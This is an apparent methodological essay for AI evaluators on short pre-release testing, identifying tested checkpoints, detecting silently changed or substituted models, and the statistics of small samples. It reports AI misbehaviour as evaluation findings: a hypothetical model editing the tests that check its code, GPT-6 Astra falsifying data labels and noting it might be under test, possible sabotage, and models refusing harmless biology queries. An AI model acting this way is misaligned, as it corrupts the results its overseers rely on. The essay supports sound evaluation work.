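The follow-up test affects what a team can conclude about why a model behaves as it does. Suppose the reviewers notice that M sometimes edits the tests that check its code. The five-day team can report how often this happened in the transcripts, but the twenty-day team can also rerun the tasks with instructions that explicitly forbid it and see whether M still does it. Without that experiment, the five-day team should not claim to know why M edits the tests.

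A new checkpoint from the developer partway through can disrupt either schedule. The twenty-day team could repeat its main set in two days. The five-day team would have to choose between finishing its test of the old checkpoint and starting a much smaller test of the new one, so it should decide in advance which it would do.

### Publishing a partial result or none

Sometimes an evaluator runs out of time before she can answer her main question. This happened to Apollo with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it decided not to give any formal assessment of the model at that stage.

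The case for declining is that readers can mistake a limited test for approval. If Apollo had reported low rates of deception from tests that it did not consider sufficient, the figures would have appeared in Anthropic's system card under an independent evaluator's name. Many readers would remember the figures without the reservations. But declining did not delay the release, and it left outsiders with no formal findings from Apollo's work. Once a checkpoint is no longer available, nobody else can test it to fill that gap.

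Seven months later, Apollo made a different choice with GPT-6 Astra, allowing OpenAI to publish results from six test environments after three days of testing. In the simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of the 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in the 20,000 control runs, where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Because of these mentions and the short window, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend.

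The 17 falsified runs still show that this checkpoint sometimes falsified data in that task, and a longer test would not have changed that. The low rate is much weaker evidence about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. OpenAI printed Apollo's reservation in the same section of the system card as the figures.

Publishing a partial result seems better than declining to publish one when the evaluator has observed something specific and the developer agrees to print her reservations alongside it. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI published four completed tests related to how easily people can monitor the model, and said it could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. Declining makes more sense when the evaluator has found nothing wrong but doubts her tests would have caught a problem. She can still list the tests she ran and the days of access she had, without giving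 a verdict.

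## Establishing which model was tested

A dated model name does not fully identify what an evaluator tested, because a hosted model's answers also depend on instructions, filters and software that the provider can change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, contrast this with ordinary software, for which a security report can give the program's hash, a code computed from the file that changes whenever the file does. Readers can use the hash to check that they have the same file, but providers of hosted models publish nothing equivalent.

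To identify the system as closely as possible, an evaluator needs to establish the following.

| Part | What to establish |
|---|---|
| Snapshot or checkpoint | The dated name, or the developer's own label for an unreleased checkpoint |
| Access route | The provider's own interface, a cloud platform, a consumer app or a reseller |
| System prompt | Any standing instructions that the evaluator or the provider puts before each request |
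| Safety filters | Which filters were on, and what happened to a blocked request |
| Reasoning setting | How much the model could reason before answering, and the limit on its output |
| Tools | Search, calculator, code execution and the version of the scaffold |
| Dates | The first and last request |

The evaluator can choose or observe most of these, but only the provider knows which checkpoint is running, how the filters work and whether it adds its own system prompt. During a pre-release window, she can ask the developer to state these facts in writing and say whether it plans to release the same checkpoint.

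Outsiders have to rely on public documentation. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a central list of the snapshots that their aliases currently point to. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one described in its safety report. Names can confuse even specialists. *Silent Updates* gives claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, while Anthropic's documentation describes it as a snapshot.

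### A tested checkpoint that differs from the release

In December 2024 OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation to test an unreleased version of its reasoning model o3, which the foundation now calls o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that this version scored 75.7% on 100 private tasks from the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning test with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

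OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 and the preview were different models. It had tuned the released model for chat and products, added image input, and given it less computing power than the preview. It had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but had not trained the released model directly on the test. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and ARC Prize's results cannot separate their effects.

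The setting names are also misleading. ARC Prize described the preview's six-sample run as "low compute", but "low" for the released model is a reasoning setting that users can choose. A reader who compares the preview's 76% at "low" with the released model's 41% at "low" is comparing different settings as well as different models.

Missing answers explain little of the gap. At the medium setting, the released model returned no answer on seven of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted these as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 tasks, and these tended to be easier. For that reason, ARC Prize left the model's score on them off its leaderboard, even though at 82% it looks close to the preview's result.

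By contrast, the early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was weaker than the version that Anthropic's partners later used. An evaluator therefore cannot treat a pre-release score as a minimum or a maximum for the released model, but can report the checkpoint's label with the score and repeat part of the test after release. On the day OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize updated its December post to note that the released version was not the one it had tested.

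### A different model answers

Sometimes an evaluator requests one model and another answers. Classifiers could divert a request from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic said it would tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched models automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event. Evaluators who saved only the text of the answers could not tell which model had written them. The API returned a refusal for a flagged request unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback.

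The share of affected requests varied widely.

| Who reported it | What they counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions of all users, early data | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic's 5% figure covers everyone who used the model, and many of them presumably never asked about biology or hacking. Benchmarks contain far more science questions than ordinary use does, so an evaluator cannot use the figure to estimate how much of her own test Fable 5 answered.

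Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) discloses that the company ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The combined system scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, but 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 38 percentage points of the score, or about two in five correct answers.

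On Agents' Last Exam, the switch could happen partway through a task, so both models contributed to a single result. The evaluators reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The classifiers had selected the diverted tasks by subject, so the gap does not measure the difference between the two models. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest had a pass rate of 22.8%, the overall rate would be about 21%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%. Readers could check such figures if they had a record of which model produced each response.

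Later models have the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says its safeguards automatically send many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

The best-known study of changes in a model's behaviour is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of the numbers were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

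Much of GPT-4's drop in accuracy came from how it responded to an instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote out its working and averaged 638 characters per answer. The June version averaged four characters and called nearly every number composite, which is correct for half the numbers in this set. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of about 9 points instead of 33.

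Dong and colleagues cite the study by Chen and colleagues when they warn that providers may update models silently. But the study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time, so users could have avoided the drop by staying on the March snapshot. The study is better evidence of how much results can differ between snapshots that a paper might call only "GPT-4".

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to detecting an unannounced model change. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

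Continuous monitoring gives a better idea of how common such changes are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin's group, queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models run by hosting companies, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The study set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so it could have missed small changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) later monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. It covered mostly cheap endpoints, so the rate may not apply to the most capable models.

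A provider can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

OpenAI's older interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code for the configuration of software and hardware that produced it. These codes once offered a partial way to notice changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of them from six model names between March and May 2026, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. Each name, including those of dated snapshots, returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code never accounted for more than 19% of a name's answers.

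The code therefore cannot prove a model's identity, but this does not show that the snapshots' behaviour was changing. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the code covers, and many configurations may give nearly identical answers. Chauvin's group monitored one of the six names, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from June to December 2025 and detected no change. OpenAI has since deprecated the code.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect in the same snapshot that appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight in June. The authors checked their protocol and the endpoint's name and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. A fault in their own software could also produce eight exact zeros, for example if it stopped parsing the model's replies correctly. If they had saved the model's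 answers to a fixed set of unrelated prompts in May, they could have sent the same prompts in June to check whether the model had changed.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Comparing single answers is not enough to establish which model was tested, because the same model can answer a question differently each time. In Chen and colleagues' study, a single version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that allows for this variation. The test needs only samples of text, so it works on closed models. An evaluator could use it to compare answers she saved during her access window with new ones collected after the model's release.

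1. **State the null hypothesis.** For the chosen prompts, the two endpoints give every possible answer with the same probability.
2. **Collect the samples.** In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. They drew an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, or 250 answers per sample, at temperature 1.
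3. **Measure similarity.** For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same character. (When the raw tokens are available, the test can compare those instead.)
4. **Calculate the statistic.** Add the average similarity within A to the average similarity within B, then subtract twice the average similarity between A and B. This is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the two distributions.
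5. **Find the p-value.** Pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the statistic. After doing this 1,000 times, reject the null hypothesis if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one.

For example, suppose two answers from A match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from B. If an answer from A and one from B match in nine on average, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If M has not changed, the average between samples should also be about 12, which gives a statistic near zero. The random splits show how far from zero the statistic can get by chance.

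A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against two kinds of alteration: quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. When they compared 13 models with each other, the test detected every swap in every trial, except between some Llama models, where power was about 75%.

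Small changes are harder to detect. Chauvin's group built a benchmark of slightly altered models and measured how well several methods distinguished them from the originals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Model Equality Testing scored 0.67 and the group's own log-probability method scored 0.92, but many endpoints do not return the probabilities that the second method needs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the power to detect quantization in smaller models was below 20%, and usually near the 5% false-alarm rate. These results are well below those of Gao and colleagues, so an evaluator cannot assume 77% power for her own prompts. She can measure that power by running the test on an open-weight model and a quantized copy.

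Another method, the rank-based uniformity test, compares each answer with the probabilities from a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the auditor has to run that copy herself, so she cannot use the method on a closed model whose weights she does not have.

### Audits of substituted models

Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as a completely different model would have.

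*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited a riskier access route, "shadow APIs". These are unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the developer does not sell access. The audit found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, including 116 that had passed peer review.

The team tested eight models on each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. It used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model. On two services, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so false alarms would explain only about one of the eleven mismatches.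 Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% in the same trial and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

Fingerprinting identified all three services as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% for Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. Model Equality Testing found no difference between the three services and Google's endpoint on competition mathematics, but it flagged all three as different on two sets of harmful requests. The result of an identity test can therefore depend on the auditor's choice of prompts.

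Similar benchmark scores are also weak evidence that two models are the same. One service's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang and colleagues tested the real versions of both, GPT-4o mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on the GPQA science questions, but on harder mathematics they scored 14.44% and 3.33%.

The audit covered three services for a limited period. It cannot show which models were used in the experiments reported in the 187 papers, and the researchers can no longer check with the four services that have closed.

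### Saving reference answers during the window

An evaluator can run an identity test later only if she collects sample A while she has access. She could save 20 answers to each of 25 prompts on the first day and do the same on the last day, for a total of 1,000 answers. If each answer is 50 tokens long, the answers would cost $2.50 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens. The prompts and any reasoning the model does before answering would cost extra. She also needs to keep the exact prompts, the settings and the time of each request.

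An evaluator can compare answers to the same prompts from the first and last days of access to test whether the system changed in between. If she finds a difference, she should ask the developer about it before access ends, because her main results may cover two systems. If she finds none, she can send the same prompts to the released model and compare its answers with both earlier sets.

Some of the reference prompts should come from the subjects she is evaluating. Wikipedia extracts would probably not trigger a cybersecurity filter, so they could give a match even if the developer had made that filter much stricter, as Anthropic did before it restored Fable 5. She should not use her private test questions as reference prompts, because she may need to resend them under different data-retention terms.

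Chauvin and colleagues offer a method that is more sensitive to small changes. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the model's answer, since even a slight change to the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, the evaluator sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. She then saves 50 answers to each of five such prompts. A later check requires only three new answers per prompt.

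This method scored about 0.9 on the slightly altered models, and still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of further training. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. However, the method depends on setting the temperature, which the newest version of Anthropic's interface no longer allows.

### What a match proves

A match means that the test found no difference, and how strongly this suggests that the model is unchanged depends on the test's power. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the model is as likely to have changed as not. If her test detects 77% of changes and gives false alarms 5% of the time, a match lowers the probability of a change from 50% to about 19%. With 20% power and the same false alarm rate, the probability falls only to about 46%.

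A match also applies only to the prompts, settings and dates tested. It does not cover a filter that none of the prompts triggered, or a reasoning setting the evaluator did not use. It cannot rule out deliberate deception either, because a provider that recognised the prompts could tune a new model to give the old answers.

The test may find a difference even when the weights are the same, because a new system prompt or different serving software can also change the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host. A detectable difference may also have little effect on the evaluation's score. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation across the Llama endpoints between the statistical distance and the difference in accuracy on a coding test (R² = 0.39).

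Providers could offer stronger proof through attestation, which Ristea and Mavroudis describe. The provider runs the model on secure hardware that signs each answer with a record of the exact configuration. A later reader could then check that two answers came from the same system without seeing its weights. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that AI companies have not yet deployed at scale.

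Without attestation or saved reference answers, an evaluator whose access has ended can only report the model name, the access route, the dates and what the developer told her. If she tested a checkpoint before release, she should state that her findings are about that checkpoint, and apply them to the released model only if the developer has confirmed that the two are the same.

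## How well a small sample represents the model

Even an evaluator who knows exactly which model she tested has seen only a sample of what it does. In the invoice example, M got 130 of 200 invoices right. Whether that 65% is representative depends on what she wants to apply it to, which might be other invoices, a second run on the same 200, M with a different reasoning setting, or M a month later.

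The usual 95% confidence interval for this score runs from about 58% to 72%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of studies like this one. The interval accounts for chance in which invoices she picked and in how M answered them. It applies to other invoices only if the 200 resemble a random sample of the kind she cares about. If she typed them all in one neat layout, the interval can't be used to estimate how well M handles crumpled receipts.

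Confidence intervals usually don't account for differences in test settings and dates. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) sent one prompt to 11 models under two output limits. Eight models failed to return a valid answer at 1,500 tokens, but all 11 succeeded at 8,000. A thousand more runs at the lower limit would have narrowed the confidence interval without revealing that the limit was the problem. Sarkar also cites Messing's finding that ordinary standard errors (the typical gap between a sample's score and the true average) are 40–60% too small because they omit variation in the judge model and prompt wording. A reported error of 5 points should then be between about 8 and 12.5 points.

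Dates matter because a short window may fall entirely within an unusual period, such as the weeks of Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025.

Short evaluations also tend to sample few tasks. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one task, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. A strong result on one long research task can be informative, but repeating that task many times would not show how the model does on a different one.

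### More tasks or more runs

Suppose an evaluator gives M a set of n tasks and runs it K times on each. Her score depends on luck in two ways. M finds some tasks easier than others, so the score depends on which ones she chose, and the between-task variance measures how much M's chance of success differs from task to task. M may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and the within-task variance measures this. If the tasks are unrelated and the runs independent, then

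variance of the mean score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. K divides only the within-task variance, because repeats average out random variation in M's results on a task but cannot correct for an unusual choice of tasks.

METR's results for GPT-5 give an idea of realistic between-task and within-task variances. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, its chances of success on the three groups are 1, 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.5. The squared distances from that average are 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so the between-task variance is 0.17. Results vary from run to run only in the mixed group, where the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average within-task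 variance is 0.08.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these exact tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 5.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 tasks, six runs each | 600 | 4.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 600 tasks, one run each | 600 | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Running the same 100 tasks six times reduces the first standard error only from 5.0 to 4.3 points, and even unlimited repeats would leave it at 4.1. Using those 600 runs on 600 different tasks would reduce it to 2.0. Repeats probably help even less across a whole test suite, because these figures come from tasks close to the limit of GPT-5's ability, where mixed results are most common.

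Repeats are still worth buying when tasks are expensive. If a new task costs C times as much as one more run, the most precise score for a given budget comes from this number of runs per task:

K = √(C × within-task variance / between-task variance)

With the variances above, six runs per task is about right when a new task costs 75 times as much as a run (C = 75). METR's tasks are expensive because software engineers have to attempt each one, typically about four times, so that METR can measure how long it takes them. For an evaluator who takes questions from a large free collection, C might be 2 or less, and she should run each question once.

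She can rarely write good new tasks during an access window, so repeating the existing ones may be the only way to use spare hours. Repeats are especially useful if someone may later get access to M again. That person would use the same tasks, so luck in choosing them would not affect the comparison, and the last column of the table applies. Suppose M scores five points lower the second time. With one run per task on each occasion, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points, so the drop could easily be chance. With six runs per task on each occasion, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

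After a single failed run, evaluators also cannot tell whether M can never do the task or completes it half the time. If the ability is dangerous, even one success in six runs is important to know about.

### Related tasks

The formula assumes that tasks are unrelated, but many test sets contain families of related tasks, such as ten versions of one debugging problem. A model that solves one version will probably solve the others. If each family has m tasks and results within a family have a correlation of r, the variance of a score from one run per task grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. If the 600 tasks from the table formed 60 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be 3.7. The standard error would rise from 2.0 points to 3.9, about the same as for 162 unrelated tasks.

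METR's time horizon suite has 228 tasks in 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and called the assumption that all runs are independent "certainly wrong". METR corrects for the dependence between runs by giving each task less weight the larger its family is, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task instead of 16 times. It also calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new data set at random from the original, with some items appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result each time. METR draws whole families first, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks.

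The resulting intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. In a March 2026 analysis, METR identified the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. For example, leaving out the 34 tasks with public descriptions and solutions changed most models' 50% time horizons by 5–10%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to about seven.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five research engineering tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of runs, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in at most half. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply very good at this kind of problem. If so, both figures are calculated correctly, and the difference between them depends on how many such problems the suite contains.

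### Behaviour that never appears

An evaluator may run hundreds of tests for a rare behaviour, such as deliberate sabotage, and find no cases, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the behaviour appears in each run with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

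The limit comes from taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The right side becomes almost exactly −3. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the left side is about −np, and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 runs produce no cases, the upper limit is therefore about 1%.

An upper limit of 1% does not rule out rarer behaviour that could matter a great deal. If M does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, the evaluator has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing it in 300 runs. She would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A public service that handled a million similar requests a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily.

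Apollo found 17 cases of falsified data in 10,000 ordinary runs of GPT-6 Astra. With only 100 runs, the number it used for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had a 16% chance of seeing at least one case. It found no cases in 20,000 control runs, which puts the upper limit on the rate under control conditions at 0.015%. However, all 30,000 runs used the same simulated research task, so this limit is weak evidence about other tasks.

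Related prompts weaken the rule of three for the same reason. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten runs on each of 30 prompts, and that some prompts always trigger M's harmful behaviour while the rest never do. The ten runs on a prompt then give no more information than one. The evaluator has effectively made 30 observations, so the upper limit is about 10% instead of 1%. If one prompt in 100 triggers the behaviour, she has a 26% chance of including such a prompt among her 30. With 300 unrelated prompts, the chance would be 95%.

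Most evaluations probably fall between these extremes, but an evaluator who has seen no sabotage cannot estimate from her data how strongly the runs on each prompt are related. She can report both limits, 1% if all runs are independent and 10% if only the prompts are. Both limits apply only to prompts like hers. If she wrote them to provoke sabotage, the rate among ordinary users may be much lower, though users may also send prompts she never thought of.

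### How often a ranking survives

Sarkar audited one of his own model rankings to test how far such a ranking could be trusted. Eight open-weight model variants had each listed the rules and conditions in a set of prompts. The score measured how closely a model's lists agreed when it was given the same prompt again, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

The audit bootstrapped the prompts with 10,000 resamples. For each resample, it used the same draw of prompts for all eight models and ranked the models again.

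| Original position | Model | Prompts | Score | Resamples in which it kept its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 2 | gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 3–6 | Four models | 6–20 each | 0.70–0.80 | 27–48% each |
| 7 | qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| 8 | gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

The gap in scores was large enough for a small sample to place gpt-oss:120b last. It scored 0.39, while the smaller gpt-oss:20b scored 0.77 on the same 18 prompts. The sample could not separate the two leaders, which were 0.02 apart, especially since one of them had completed only three prompts, and perhaps the easier ones. The provider has since retired both leaders, so nobody can settle their order by running more prompts on the same endpoint.

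Two models' scores can also differ just because the models were scored on different prompts. In the table, minimax-m2.1 scores 0.96 and the related minimax-m2.7 scores 0.70, but only two prompts had usable results from both models, and both scored a perfect 1 on those. That is too little data to tell whether one model is more consistent than the other.

The ranking depended partly on how repeat results were handled, a choice unrelated to sampling. Sarkar had collected the data in several rounds and sometimes had two sets of results for the same model and prompt. It was reasonable to keep either the set from the round with the larger budget or the earliest set. Switching between these rules changed the scores of four models and the ranks of three of them.

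Sarkar suggests dividing the models in a small ranked table into three groups: clearly consistent, clearly inconsistent and undetermined. Most of the eight models are undetermined. Requiring a model to keep its exact position is a strict test, since a slip from fourth to fifth counts as a failure even if the score hardly changes. The audit covers only one specialised task, so its percentages do not apply to other leaderboards. Evaluators with saved results can run the same bootstrap on their own tables without querying any model.

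### When the tasks are too easy

METR's March 2026 estimate of the 50% time horizon for the early Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The task suite limited this estimate because it had few tasks hard enough for the model.

To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Estimating that length accurately requires both shorter and longer tasks, including some that the model usually fails. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). No task in the suite takes a human more than 30 hours.

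Much of the suite is almost irrelevant for a strong model. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take a human up to four minutes, and argues that this adds practically no information about its time horizon. Such tasks can still distort the estimate. When METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Changing them to successes makes the curve steeper, which lowers the estimate even though the model's record has improved.

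A rough calculation suggests that 31 long tasks are too few to estimate a model's time horizon precisely. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gave a success rate of 80% on tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes and 50% on tasks of 12 hours. Suppose Mythos Preview's curve had the same slope and all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours. A model with a horizon of 8.5 hours should pass about 16 of them, one with a horizon of 16 hours about 19, and one with a horizon of 55 hours about 24. Chance would typically move these counts by two or three, so luck could make a model with a 16-hour horizon appear to have a 55-hour one.

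The lower end of the interval has better support than the upper end. If the early checkpoint had a horizon of only three or four hours, it should have failed most of the long tasks, and METR could have observed that directly. No task is close to 55 hours long, so the upper end comes from extending the curve past the data. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, so "at least 16 hours" seems to mark the limit of what the suite can measure well. A cautious lower bound is 8.5 hours.

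The same problem had already affected Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and says it is so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the suite. That range contains Mythos Preview's whole interval, so the two intervals cannot show which model is better. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

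Even the 8.5-hour limit depends on METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human timings and relied on an expert's estimate. The tasks with the longest listed times are the most likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR calculated that correcting for such errors could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but stressed that this range was very uncertain.

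In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that correcting for humans' failed attempts instead raised the horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

A lower bound on a model's abilities is more secure when it is stated in terms of the tasks the model solved. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and that will remain true even if METR revises its estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The tasks did not provide an upper bound. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, and said it would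 need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

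## Handling refused, unfinished and excluded runs

A confidence interval assumes that the evaluator has results for all the runs she planned, or for a random sample of them. By the end of an access window, some results are usually missing because the model refused a task or ran out of time, or because the evaluator excluded runs she did not trust. She can repeat those runs while she has access. Afterwards, she has to decide how to score the missing results, and her choice can change the overall result more than sampling error does.

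### Why the missing runs are rarely a random subset

Long tasks are the most likely to hit a time limit and tend to be hard. In April 2025, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's o4-mini on its 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at the high reasoning setting. The model returned answers to only 29 tasks and got 89% of those right, although it had scored about 42% at the medium setting. Earlier answers were more accurate than later ones, and models using less computing power tended to fail the tasks it left unanswered. ARC Prize warned that the partial results probably overstated the model's ability.

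The evaluator's own software may have been part of the cause. ARC Prize later reported that its test program made only synchronous calls, which wait for the complete answer, and that these calls kept timing out at high reasoning limits.

Safety filters can remove most of a subject from an evaluation. The biology software company LatchBio found that Claude Fable 5.1 refused many biological queries, including harmless ones, and sometimes stopped well into a task. In 40% of the refusals that came partway through an analysis, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on gene activity in single cells. Work on model organisms (species that laboratories routinely study, such as mice) led to fewer refusals. If an evaluator drops the refused tasks, the biology score mostly measures performance on the parts of biology that the filter allows.

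Judge models sometimes refuse requests too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 judge models to choose the more relevant of two passages from a collection of COVID-19 research. A Claude Sonnet model refused about 25% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5%, while the other 23 judges refused none.

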